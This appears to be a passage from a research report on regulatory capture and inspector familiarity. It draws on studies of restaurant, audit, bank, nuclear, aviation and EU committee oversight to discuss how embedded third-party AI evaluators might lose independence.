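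They found no significant effect on spills, injuries and other incidents in the following year. Stricter inspection may not have improved safety, or serious incidents may be too rare for the data to show a difference. They suspected that familiar inspectors identify with the people they inspect, and cited a government investigation in which platform staff said things like "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from writing up violations. They also cited an early version of Jin and Lee's restaurant study as evidence of collusion, but Jin and Lee rejected that explanation in a later version.

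The published version, *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016), is about the size of inspection teams, so the result on familiarity rests on the 2013 discussion paper. When bad weather closed part of the Lake Jackson district, inspectors who could not reach their own platforms joined colleagues elsewhere. Muehlenbachs and colleagues used this to estimate that one extra inspector added about 0.25 whole-platform shutdown orders per inspection, compared with an average of 0.034. The estimate is imprecise, and most of the effect seems to come from adding a third inspector to a team of two. A larger team may notice more or be harder to persuade, and either way it might provide some of the benefit of rotation without reassigning anyone.

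### Rotating accountants

American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the effects of this rule from 2008 to 2014, using confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner. On average, Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality fell the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought the benefits of a fresh look.

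They did find that after a compulsory change of partner, audit hours went up and fees went down, so the audit firm was doing more work for less money. Both moved back over the new partner's term. The most likely reason is that the new partner had to learn the client, though the extra hours could also reflect a thorough first look, like the one Florida's newcomers gave restaurants. Hours are an indirect measure of lost knowledge, and the study does not show that new partners missed errors their predecessors would have caught. Audit firms eased the handover by having the successor shadow the outgoing partner. In an earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), Gipper and colleagues reported that unscheduled changes of partner and switches to another audit firm were more disruptive than compulsory rotation, and more likely to affect quality.

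These results don't contradict the studies of restaurants and factories. A lead partner is one member of a team, and most of that team may stay when the partner changes. Because of the five-year limit, the sample also includes no partners who stayed with a client for fifteen years, so it can't show what would happen without a limit.

### Cleaner site, tired inspector or lenient one?

When a returning inspector reports less, the site may be cleaner, the inspector may have looked less hard, or the inspector may have seen problems and let them go. The recall data are evidence against the first explanation, at least for medical devices. None of these studies separates inattention from leniency.

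A better design would send two inspectors to the same site on the same day, one returning and one new to it, chosen by lot and working separately. Both would see the same conditions, so improvements at the site could not explain a difference between their reports. The overlap between the reports would also allow a rough estimate of how many violations both had missed. Suppose the newcomer reports 9 violations and the returning inspector 6, with 5 on both lists. The newcomer found 5 of the returning inspector's 6 (83%), and the returning inspector found 5 of the newcomer's 9 (56%). If the two searches were independent and every violation was equally easy to find, the site had about 9 × 6 / 5 = 10.8 violations. Some violations are harder to find than others, so the true number would probably be higher.

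If a returning inspector reports less, researchers would need to know what the inspector saw to explain why. If a body camera recorded mouse droppings that the inspector left out of the report, that would suggest leniency, or a judgement that they didn't matter. If the inspector never opened the cupboard, that would suggest inattention. Researchers could also plant a few faults in advance, so that they know some of what the inspector should find.

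### What carries over to AI evaluation

This design suits AI testing better than kitchen inspections. A developer can give two teams access to the same version of a model, and the software can log every test they run. The logs would then show whether a team that didn't report a dangerous answer had left it out deliberately or never run the relevant test. But the developer would have to let both teams in, and outsiders would need access to the logs, which current confidentiality terms often forbid.

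The inspection counts themselves transfer poorly to AI evaluation. Florida's inspectors returned to roughly the same kitchen with the same 55 items, whereas an AI evaluator usually returns to a different model and has no agreed list of violations. If METR's latest review of Anthropic's work had contained half as many criticisms as the one before, the drop might have reflected safer practice, a narrower question, less access or a more forgiving reviewer.

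Narrowed attention could do more harm in AI evaluation than in restaurant inspection. A restaurant inspector has some reason to return to the corners that were dirty last time, because the building has not changed. A new model may fail in ways its predecessor did not, so an evaluator who repeats the tests that worked before may look in the wrong places. The evaluator's knowledge of the company's records, tools and staff goes out of date more slowly.

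Tailored compliance is also a plausible risk. A developer that has worked with the same evaluator for two years knows its usual tests, and its engineers will fix what those tests reveal. The evaluator would then find fewer problems even if it worked as hard as ever, and a newcomer with different tests might find many more. Changing the tests would remedy this without changing the people who run them.

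If most of the drop in findings comes between an inspector's first and second visits, as the Florida pattern suggests, replacing inspectors every few years recovers little of it. Ball and colleagues therefore favoured never sending the same inspector back. An embedded evaluator has no separate visits, however, and nobody has measured how long a fresh perspective lasts when the evaluator works at the developer every day.

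Restaurant inspectors are also easier to replace frequently. Florida had around 220 active inspectors a year, and any of them could inspect an unfamiliar kitchen using the standard form. An embedded AI evaluator is more like an audit partner, whose successor needs extra hours even with time to prepare the handover.

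## What happened when examiners worked inside the firms they examined?

Some American bank and nuclear examiners spend every working day at the firm they examine, whereas Florida's restaurant inspectors visited a kitchen about every six months. Some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf. The bank, nuclear and Boeing arrangements are the closest precedents for embedded AI evaluators. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from official inquiries, testimony and one examiner's secret recordings, so there are few measurements, but these accounts show who overruled whom, which inspection counts can't show.

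### The New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, supervises several of the largest American banks. Before the 2008 crisis, it stationed "relationship managers" inside these banks, who called in a specialist when a subject needed a closer look. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker, why its supervisors had failed to see the crisis coming.

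Beim worked with eight senior officials and interviewed dozens of employees, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, he found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and that managers weakened findings to reach consensus. Specialists complained that relationship managers acted as gatekeepers for "their" banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. The public learned of the report only because a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

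Three weeks is hardly long enough for an examiner to form friendships at a bank. If the supervisor was right, new examiners were probably learning from their colleagues to defer to the bank, and moving one examiner into such a team would have changed little.

In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a great deal of "weak form" capture, in which a regulator doesn't strictly enforce the rules, but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. Weak form capture is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

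Beim gave two reasons why regulators were timid. Able ones in mid-career hope for a well-paid job at a bank, and they need bankers to explain things to them. Around 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. He spent several hours explaining them, and the officials still had only an elementary understanding. He said regulators can demand data but have to talk to people to learn what the data mean, and that people who feel under attack hand over only the facts.

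After the crisis, the New York Fed permanently stationed specialists inside the banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the Goldman Sachs team in October 2011. The New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014.

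On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman emailed the resident team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that closed that Sunday. Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them, for a fee that the team's leader, Michael Silva, put at $40 million. This reduced the capital Santander needed just as European regulators were demanding more. Silva thought the deal was "legal but shady" and told his team he wanted to keep Goldman nervous.

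Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. At the meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the regulators moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such things in future, although the law required banks to answer the New York Fed's questions. The team then discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything. The recordings don't show whether anyone sent it.

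Being on site got the team advance notice of the deal and a chance to read its terms, but only two days before it closed. The worry about future disclosures is a drawback of contact, and it resembles the one METR and Redwood admitted to after the Hugging Face investigation. Much of the restraint had other causes, though. Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because he didn't want the Fed to assert powers it lacked. Silva also didn't seem especially sympathetic to Goldman. He told his team how disappointed he had been when its executives balked at helping to rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008, and how the panic that followed had made him physically sick. A supervisor who dreads another panic may go easy on a bank without identifying with it.

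Segarra was dismissed after a dispute over whether Goldman had a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told regulators that there was "no one policy per se", and another said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. She and another examiner who was present said that specialists from the teams examining other banks agreed with her when they compared findings in April 2012. But a member of the resident team pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and the New York Fed's lawyers decided that Goldman had a policy.

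Michael Silva, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman Sachs, pressed examiner Carmen Segarra to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a conflict-of-interest policy. She refused, but offered to let her superiors change the conclusion after she submitted it. A week later Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

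The New York Fed says it dismissed her for poor performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether the Fed had retaliated. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and her manager told her that people thought she had sharp elbows. Two compliance experts who were former bank examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not meet the Fed's guidance, which supports her view. Her recordings cover one team at one bank, and she was in conflict with her employer.

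Segarra's case doesn't fit Beim's point about jobs very well. Silva did leave for GE Capital in 2013, and Beim asked how he could not have had the possibility of such a move in the back of his mind. But Segarra, the toughest examiner on the team, had interviewed at Goldman at least three times. At the U.S. Senate hearing where Beim testified, a speaker described a clearer abuse, in which an examiner left the New York Fed for Goldman and then received confidential information from a former colleague.

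### What the Fed changed

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, described the reforms to the same subcommittee. Examiners now spent more time at headquarters and less at the banks, and reviewed the same subject at several banks at once. The New York Fed evaluated them on their willingness to share insights. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve, on which New York had three of 16 seats, now made the most consequential decisions about the largest institutions, so that no single person or regional bank could settle an important matter. Dudley said New York would continue to move examiners to another institution after three to five years.

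Rotation had therefore been tried before, and the deference that Beim and Segarra described had persisted despite it. The committee is harder to judge. It makes it harder for a bank to win over the people who decide, but Beim had blamed too much consensus, and a committee in Washington adds another stage at which colleagues can soften a finding. He told the senators that centralising authority was a mistake and that junior officers should have more authority.

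The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the new system three years later in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). The report credits the system with making decisions more transparent and with giving regional staff ways to take their views directly to the Board of Governors in Washington. But GAO found weak guidance and monitoring. The Fed also did not systematically collect data on where its examiners had worked before and where they went next. It needed that data to apply its revolving-door rules, and without it nobody could test Beim's suspicion about jobs.

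Dudley said that banks' improved strength was a good measure of supervision. The largest banks had more than doubled their best-quality capital since 2009, but regulators had raised capital requirements in the same period, so it is hard to tell from the improvement whether examiners had become braver.

### Are bank supervisors stricter from further away?

Europe offers a better test, because some banks moved to a more distant supervisor and others did not. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervising about 130 of the euro area's largest banks. Each of these banks now has a joint team of ECB staff and officials from its home country and other euro countries. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors, under the same rules.

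In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied how this affected German banks' risk weights. A risk weight determines how much of a loan counts when a regulator calculates the capital a bank must hold. With a weight of 50%, a €100 million loan counts as €50 million, so a bank with a 10.5% capital requirement needs €5.25 million of capital for it. The banks calculated the weights with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. A lenient supervisor could let a bank underestimate its risks and hold less capital.

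Haselmann and colleagues compared loans to the same company from a large bank that moved to ECB supervision and a smaller one that did not. Any change in the company's prospects would affect both loans, so it could not explain a growing gap between them. After the move, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the small banks'. In the example above, a rise from 50% to 57% would add about €735,000 to the capital required.

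Before the change, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same borrowers, yet their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 points higher. National supervisors had therefore accepted figures that made the large banks look safer than they were. Loan losses are an independent record of actual problems, which the restaurant and factory studies lacked.

The ECB was also a new supervisor and may have wanted to look tough. To separate this from the effect of distance, Haselmann and colleagues compared large banks that were all under the ECB. A bank with subsidiaries in other euro countries has more foreign officials on its joint team, and so a smaller share from its home country. Banks with a smaller home-country share reported higher risk weights. Haselmann and colleagues also found no sign that home supervisors favoured banks in trouble, as they should have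 if they were trying to protect the local economy.

However, the more distant supervisor knew less. For safer loans, the large banks' models became worse at telling which borrowers would default. The spread of their default risk estimates also shrank by 6% relative to the other banks, as one would expect if a less informed supervisor pushed banks towards similar figures. The large banks also cut lending to the same company by about 10% more than the small banks did, and riskier loans moved to small banks that still had national supervisors. It is unclear whether the public gained overall.

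A newer study seems to point the other way. In *Subordinates in Charge*, Dessein, Lambert and colleagues (2026) examined a reform that gave lower-ranking supervisors authority over some bank branches. Those branches became 57–80% more likely to face intervention. Dessein and colleagues attribute this to better detection of misconduct and more accurate judgements of its severity, and report that the evidence doesn't fit a simple increase in strictness.

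The two results are compatible if distance from the bank reduces favouritism but also causes information to be lost. In the European case, the people closest to the big banks had been too generous to them. In the other, findings seem to have been weakened as they passed up to the people with the power to act, much as Beim said happened in New York. Neither study is about examiners based at the bank, and both measure decisions by officials who could compel a bank to comply.

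### Inspectors who live beside the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs resident inspectors who work on site at American nuclear power plants and live in the surrounding community. Its predecessor piloted the idea from 1974 to 1976. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC assigned twenty inspectors to plants in 1978. It expanded the programme faster after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and by 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site.

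*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) calls these inspectors the agency's "eyes and ears", who check the operator's activities at first hand and respond to events. An NRC employee told CNN, speaking of the agency's inspectors generally, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Officials were proposing to cut inspections at the time, so the employee had a reason to stress their value.

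The NRC tries to protect residents' judgement. *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual revised in March 2025, defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant. Residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Senior managers also ask the plants for their views of the inspection programme and check any complaints. Seeking this feedback could expose unfair inspectors, but it could also teach inspectors that plants complain about strict ones.

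NRC managers consider, among other things, whether an inspector sticks to official positions and avoids "personal interpretations and opinions". Segarra might have failed that test, although the NRC also tells managers to allow for differences of opinion that have technical merit.

Another protection is a limit on how long a resident may stay at one plant. The NRC's manual (2013) set the limit at seven years. The 2025 revision states no limit, although the commission still had one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on residents' tours and objectivity. In September 2025, the commission raised the limit to ten years because it was still having difficulty filling the posts (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

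The NRC has long faced this trade-off. In a paper on balancing objectivity against continuity of expertise, NRC staff (1997) reported that residents had less experience than in the past and that departures had risen in each of the previous four years. A limit that forces families to move can make the agency lose the experienced people it most wants to keep. The commission has asked its staff to assess later how the 2025 changes affect recruitment and retention, but that instruction doesn't mention objectivity.

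The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures would not be much help in judging objectivity. Its measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" concerns, judging by its name, the range of an inspector's experience rather than the quality of their decisions. The agency rated it red for 2025 and blamed a government shutdown, which may well be right. A better test would compare what residents report in their first and seventh years at a plant, alongside the problems that visiting inspectors find there.

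Even that comparison would now be difficult, because the NRC is cutting inspections. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), reforms approved in March 2026, together with earlier and proposed changes, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC cites better industry performance, new technology, an act of Congress and a presidential order as reasons. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that in 2025 inspectors had already begun checking only the minimum number of samples. The NRC still plans to keep at least two residents at every operating reactor. If they report fewer problems in 2027, the longer tours might be the cause, but so might the shorter inspections, since inspectors with less time would find less even if their outlook hadn't changed.

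### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a company runs its own approval unit. Boeing selected, paid and managed the engineers and others in its unit, called "authorised representatives", but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. Under the previous system, company engineers doing this job dealt more directly with FAA staff.

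The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor fed it false readings. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its investigation's findings in September 2020.

Boeing employees learned of important problems before the FAA did. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Authorised representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In 2017, Boeing also discovered that a light meant to warn of disagreement between sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. It decided to postpone the repair until 2020, and an authorised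 representative agreed. The FAA did not learn of the problem until after the first crash.

These representatives knew more than any visiting inspector could have, but the knowledge stayed inside the company. Their pay and careers also depended on Boeing, so incentives are a simpler explanation than a gradual change of outlook. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded saw potential for undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

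The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. On the 737 MAX, specialists warned that fragments from a disintegrating engine could cut the rudder cable. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical, and managers accepted the existing layout. On the 787, specialists objected when Boeing removed copper foil that helped protect the wing against lightning. Managers again sided with Boeing, which had already built about 40 aircraft without the foil.

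Neither dispute involved MCAS, so neither explains the crashes. A manager may also have good reasons to overrule a specialist, since a rule can allow for cost and practicality, and one party's staff wrote the report. Still, the specialists, who dealt with Boeing's designs in detail, held out against the company while their managers gave way. If familiarity with Boeing had been the main reason the managers gave way, the specialists would probably have done so too.

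Political pressure also pushed towards leniency. In 2012, five years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Congress told the agency to streamline its certification of aircraft. Congress encouraged still more delegation in an act of October 2018, just before the first crash, but this came too late to affect the approval. In December 2020 it changed direction, giving the FAA a say over whom companies appoint as representatives and making it an offence for company supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work.

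### A resident without legal powers

New York Fed examiners could demand documents, yet a member of the Fed's team at Goldman still worried about discouraging future disclosures. METR's six staff at Anthropic have more reason to worry, because no law requires the company to answer them and it can end the arrangement. This difference matters most for facts the company would prefer to hide. It matters less for the explanations that Beim thought regulators needed, because bank examiners can't compel bankers to be helpful either.

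METR has an advantage over the bank examiners because it can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, subject to narrow redactions. Banking rules sensibly forbid supervisors to disclose unpublished findings, because news of a problem can start a run on a bank. Outsiders learned what happened at Goldman only because Segarra had carried a recorder.

However, that right belongs to the organisation. Suppose one of the six concludes that a safeguard doesn't work, but METR's managers prefer milder wording. Confidentiality would stop that person from taking the evidence to colleagues outside the team. Even without any action by Anthropic, they would be in much the same position as Segarra.

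The Fed responded to its troubles by bringing examiners back to headquarters more often and having them compare banks with one another. METR's embedded team can't make such comparisons, and someone who sees only one company may come to regard its habits as normal.

Private evaluators are less exposed than the NRC to a president or Congress that wants lighter inspection. But an AI developer can decide how many evaluators to admit and how many hours they work, while the operator of a nuclear plant has no such control over its inspectors. Accenture's evaluators are a little closer to Boeing's representatives, because the company they check pays for the checking. Unlike Boeing's representatives, though, they are not the company's employees and have no state authority that the government could withdraw if they kept quiet about a fault.

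Officials at the New York Fed and the FAA argued over whether to use powers they had. METR cannot block a model or order a repair, so it makes no such decisions for a company to overturn. Pressure is more likely to affect the wording, contents and timing of METR's reports, and it would leave less evidence than an official overruling a specialist in writing.

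## Do joint committees change the minds of those who sit on them?

Unlike resident examiners, who move into someone else's workplace, committee members keep their own jobs and meet to agree on a text with people who work for other organizations. Political scientists have studied how this affects members mainly in the European Union, where governments send officials to many committees in Brussels. The Council of the EU, in which governments negotiate and pass laws, had about 170 working groups in 1993.

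Early theorists of European integration, such as Ernst Haas in the 1950s, expected officials who worked together across borders to shift some of their loyalty from their own country to Europe, and they welcomed this. Some people now worry that joint work in AI will shift loyalties in much the same way.

### Calculating, playing a role or being persuaded

Suppose a delegate drops an objection when nobody else supports it. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, offers three explanations. The delegate may be calculating, and give way because they expect a benefit, perhaps goodwill the next time their own country needs a favour. They may be playing a role, and give way because that is how members of this committee behave, without working out the benefit each time. Or the others may have persuaded them that the objection was wrong.

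The difference between calculation, role playing and persuasion matters most once the delegate leaves. Delegates who conform for rewards stop when the rewards stop, and those playing a role may drop it in a different meeting. A persuaded delegate keeps the new view and may argue for it to colleagues who never sat on the committee. Checkel counts both role playing and persuasion as socialisation, but only persuasion clearly qualifies if the change has to last.

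Researchers expect role playing where contact is long and intense. They expect newcomers to learn a role quickly, since people in an unfamiliar setting tend to copy those with more experience of it. They also expect persuasion to be easier when the delegate has few settled beliefs that conflict with the argument, when the meeting is private and away from domestic politics, and when the persuader argues instead of lecturing or making demands.

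### The ambassadors in Brussels

The member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies meet weekly in a committee called COREPER, which settles as much as it can before the ministers meet. COREPER satisfies most of Checkel's conditions. Its members serve about five years on average and deal with nearly every subject the EU covers. They negotiate in confidence, without even the experts from their own capitals in the room, and discuss some of the hardest problems over lunches with no interpreters or note-takers.

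For *The Janus Face of Brussels* (2005), Lewis held 118 interviews with ambassadors, deputies, advisers and others in four rounds between 1996 and 2003. Some recalled seeing their colleagues as opponents when they arrived. They learned that reading out their instructions got them nowhere, that pushing for a vote was usually bad form, and that members should drop an argument if it failed to convince the others. A German ambassador joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor, which in German sounds much like "permanent representative".

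Lewis's main case is a 1994 law that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they lived. The law was unpopular, most countries had to amend their constitutions for it, and any government could have vetoed it. Six governments asked for special treatment. Luxembourg, where citizens of other EU countries made up nearly 30% of the electorate, got an exception, and Belgium got a very narrow one. Denmark, France, Greece and Austria could credibly have threatened a veto, but none did. Each reconsidered or dropped its demand after failing to convince the other ambassadors. Lewis argues that ordinary bargaining would have produced a weaker law with more exceptions, or no law at all.

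A delegate acting only out of calculation might also have given way. The EU's treaty set a deadline of 31 December 1994, and the ambassadors would be asking one another for help on other laws within weeks. Expecting to meet again gave them a reason to cooperate, as it does for the inspector and the firm in Scholz's account of enforcement. Lewis concedes that it is often hard to tell calculation from a sense of what is proper, and he describes the committee's habits as a blend of calculation and role playing, with some persuasion. He found that the ambassadors had not transferred their loyalty and still saw themselves as representing their countries, but had also come to feel responsible for reaching agreement.

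Some ambassadors also used the committee to influence their own governments. An ambassador whose instructions had no chance of being accepted could ask the others to exaggerate their opposition, so that the government at home would think itself isolated and send better instructions. They could do this without changing their minds about the law in question. An AI evaluator and a company's safety staff could mislead the evaluator's head office in a similar way, and the head office would have little chance of finding out.

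International security bodies were probably newer to the Chinese diplomats who entered them in the 1980s and 1990s. In a 2008 book, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that persuasion occurred among a small group of them who took part in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue for Asia and the Pacific that began in 1994. Chinese officials had been wary that other powers would use the forum against China, and some of those who took part later argued for such talks at home. In arms control, Johnston put more weight on China's concern for its image, which is closer to calculation than to persuasion. But he had to infer officials' beliefs largely from interviews and published writings, and the foreign ministry chose who went.

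### Delegates who come and go

A larger study, Beyers's *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, analysed interviews with 206 national officials who around 1993 sat on the Council's working groups, a level below the ambassadors. Of these, 141 attended more or less full time, and the other 65 were Belgian officials who attended alongside their jobs at home. The officials rated nine statements about how a delegate ought to act. Five described a supranational role, such as working towards a common European policy, and four described an intergovernmental one, such as defending the national position.

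On the whole, officials whose groups met more often, or who spent more of their time on them, did not lean further towards the supranational role, though they should have if contact changed minds. Beyers also checked whether heavy involvement helped officials combine the two roles, as Lewis's ambassadors seem to have done. Among the Belgians, those who spent less than half their working time on the groups tended to endorse both roles together (a correlation of 0.48), while more involved officials were less likely to do so.

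The officials' home countries mattered more. Officials from countries whose elites favoured European integration took a more supranational view of the job, and so did those with a low opinion of their own administration. Among Belgians, this low opinion had the strongest effect on part-timers, who had the least contact with the groups. Many Belgian officials complained of poor coordination at home, and one said his only real instruction was to do what he thought appropriate, improve European decision-making and make no enemies. Similarly, an official overseeing AI who has vague instructions and little respect for their own agency might adopt a committee's outlook without spending much time on it.

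Beyers mentions that Belgium, like many countries, brings its diplomats home after two postings abroad, partly so that they don't "go native". The rule may be unnecessary, given how little effect he found, or it may be one reason he found so little. It did not apply to Belgium's ambassadors to the EU, who stayed much longer.

*Committee Governance and Socialization in the European Union* (Quaglia, De Francesco and Radaelli, 2008) reviewed surveys by Morten Egeberg, Jarle Trondal and others that found somewhat more attachment to committees. In 1999 Egeberg reported that a clear majority of transport officials from small member states felt at least some allegiance to the EU level, and that those who had sat on a committee for longer felt more loyal to it. But he called the European identity "complementary and secondary" to the national one. He compared longer-serving members with newer ones,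 so the difference may only mean that more loyal members stayed longer.

In 2003 Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal compared three kinds of EU committee using a survey of 218 national officials. In Council groups, and in the committees that supervise how the European Commission carries out EU law, delegates mostly spoke for their governments. In the Commission's expert committees, which advise it on new policy, delegates seldom had a clear mandate and gave more weight to colleagues with proven expertise than to those from large countries.

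Expert committees may also affect the ministries that send people to them. Trondal (2000), in *Multiple Institutional Embeddedness in Europe*, used 160 questionnaires and 47 interviews with Danish, Norwegian and Swedish officials. He argued that Commission expert committees weaken the foreign ministry's role in coordinating policy at home, whereas Council groups strengthen it. But in *Re-Socializing Civil Servants* (2004), he wrote that supranational roles were unlikely to replace national and sectoral ones, because officials belong to several institutions at once.

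### Officials who work for Europe full time

Changed minds should be easier to find in the European Commission, the EU's executive, than in any committee, because its officials work there every day, often for decades, and its staff rules forbid them to take instructions from any government. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) analysed 198 questionnaires from the Commission's most senior officials, 105 from 1996 and 93 from 2002. She used a seven-point scale to measure whether they thought European institutions or national governments should be at the centre of the EU.

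Hooghe found that, after adjusting for Commission officials' backgrounds, each extra year of service was associated with a rise of 0.014 points in how pro-European they were, too little to distinguish from chance. At that rate, an official would need 71 years to move by one point. The officials were clearly more pro-European than national elites or the public, which an outsider could easily have attributed to their work at the Commission. But the best predictor of their views was whether they came from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium, whose citizens are used to dividing power between levels of government.

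However, support among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30 rose by 0.077 points a year, or one point in about 13 years. Hooghe concludes that young people with little earlier experience are easier to shape. Alternatively, young recruits who disliked the Commission's outlook may have left before they were senior enough for her survey. Contrary to theory, newcomers in general did not change faster than longer-serving officials.

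Hooghe also looked for other explanations of the officials' support for Europe. About a quarter of her interviewees said they had joined the Commission partly because they believed in European integration, while 39% mentioned building a career. She found little sign that the Commission's presidents had filled the top posts with believers. In 1996, career interests explained officials' views on whether nationality should affect appointments far better than socialisation did, but they explained little about officials' views on who should lead Europe. Similarly, AI evaluators' views on whether colleagues should be free to take jobs at AI companies might depend on their own career prospects, even if their views on the dangers of AI do not.

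### Why selection is the main difficulty

Beyers and Hooghe each compared people with different amounts of exposure, but neither could compare the same people before and after. Beyers writes that the proper method would be to interview officials before they join, while they serve and after they leave. In their review, Quaglia and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Most researchers had collected data only once, from samples of 5 to 200 people, and hardly any had surveyed comparable officials who took no part. Quaglia and colleagues conclude that most effects were weak or depended on conditions that often had more to do with the home country than with the committee. They add that researchers who start from a theory of socialisation are likely to find socialisation.

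An example shows why the missing comparisons matter. Suppose a ministry scores its officials from 0 to 100 on how far they share an international committee's outlook, once before some of them join the committee and again two years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Colleagues who stayed at home | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 14 | +4 |

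The delegates moved by 8 points and colleagues who never attended moved by 4, so the remaining 4 points may be due to taking part. A researcher who followed only the delegates would credit the committee with all 8. Surveying both groups only at the end could also overstate the committee's effect, because 10 points of the final 14-point gap were there on the first day. The ministry had perhaps sent people who already cared about the subject.

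That figure is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the committee. Suppose a survey two years earlier had put the delegates at 54 and their colleagues at 48. The delegates would then have gained 6 points and their colleagues 2 before the committee met. The delegates would already have been pulling ahead by 4 points over two years, and the committee may have added nothing. The estimate can also be too low if delegates come home and win over their colleagues, because some of the committee's effect will then show up in the comparison group.

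Departures can also distort the scores, just as the Australian nursing home inspectorate could become more lenient by losing its tougher inspectors. If ten delegates average 60 and two who score 40 quit, the remaining eight average 65, so the committee looks five points more like-minded even though no delegate's score has changed.

### Following the same officials for six years

Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, are rare in this field. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, believed theirs was the first of an international organisation. They used two large surveys of European Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014. Both were anonymous, so they matched respondents by age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of entry, and found 165 people who had apparently answered both. Respondents rated two statements about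 whether the Commission or the member states should lead the EU on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers.

Most officials' views had changed only a little between the surveys. In that time, the Commission's leaders had split or merged several departments without much consultation. Average support for a leading role for the Commission fell by 0.16 points in the reorganised departments and rose by 0.16 in the others. The 0.32-point difference is statistically significant and equals about a third of a standard deviation of the changes in the sample. A change of commissioner or department head, which staff knew to expect, had no clear effect. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission does shape its officials' values, and that unexpected upheaval can interrupt or reverse the process.

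Murdoch and colleagues have stronger evidence for the effect of reorganisation than for the effect of working at the Commission. Both groups worked there, so the study has no comparison group of colleagues who stayed at home, and the modest rise in the undisturbed departments might also have occurred among officials elsewhere. The evidence on reorganisation has limits too. Staff whose department had been broken up may have rated the Commission lower out of annoyance. Only about a quarter of the 165 respondents worked in a reorganised department, and Murdoch and colleagues admit that unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the second survey. The average respondent had served for more than ten years, so the study mostly misses the early period when, in theory, attitudes change fastest.

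Murdoch and colleagues think they probably measured something closer to role playing than to persuasion. That would fit the reversal, since an outlook that a reorganisation can undo within three years was probably not deeply held. It would also fit Hooghe's tiny estimate for most senior staff. But Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *'Supranationalism' in question*, noted that researchers still disagreed about whether staff form their beliefs before or after they join.

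### How often do norms change?

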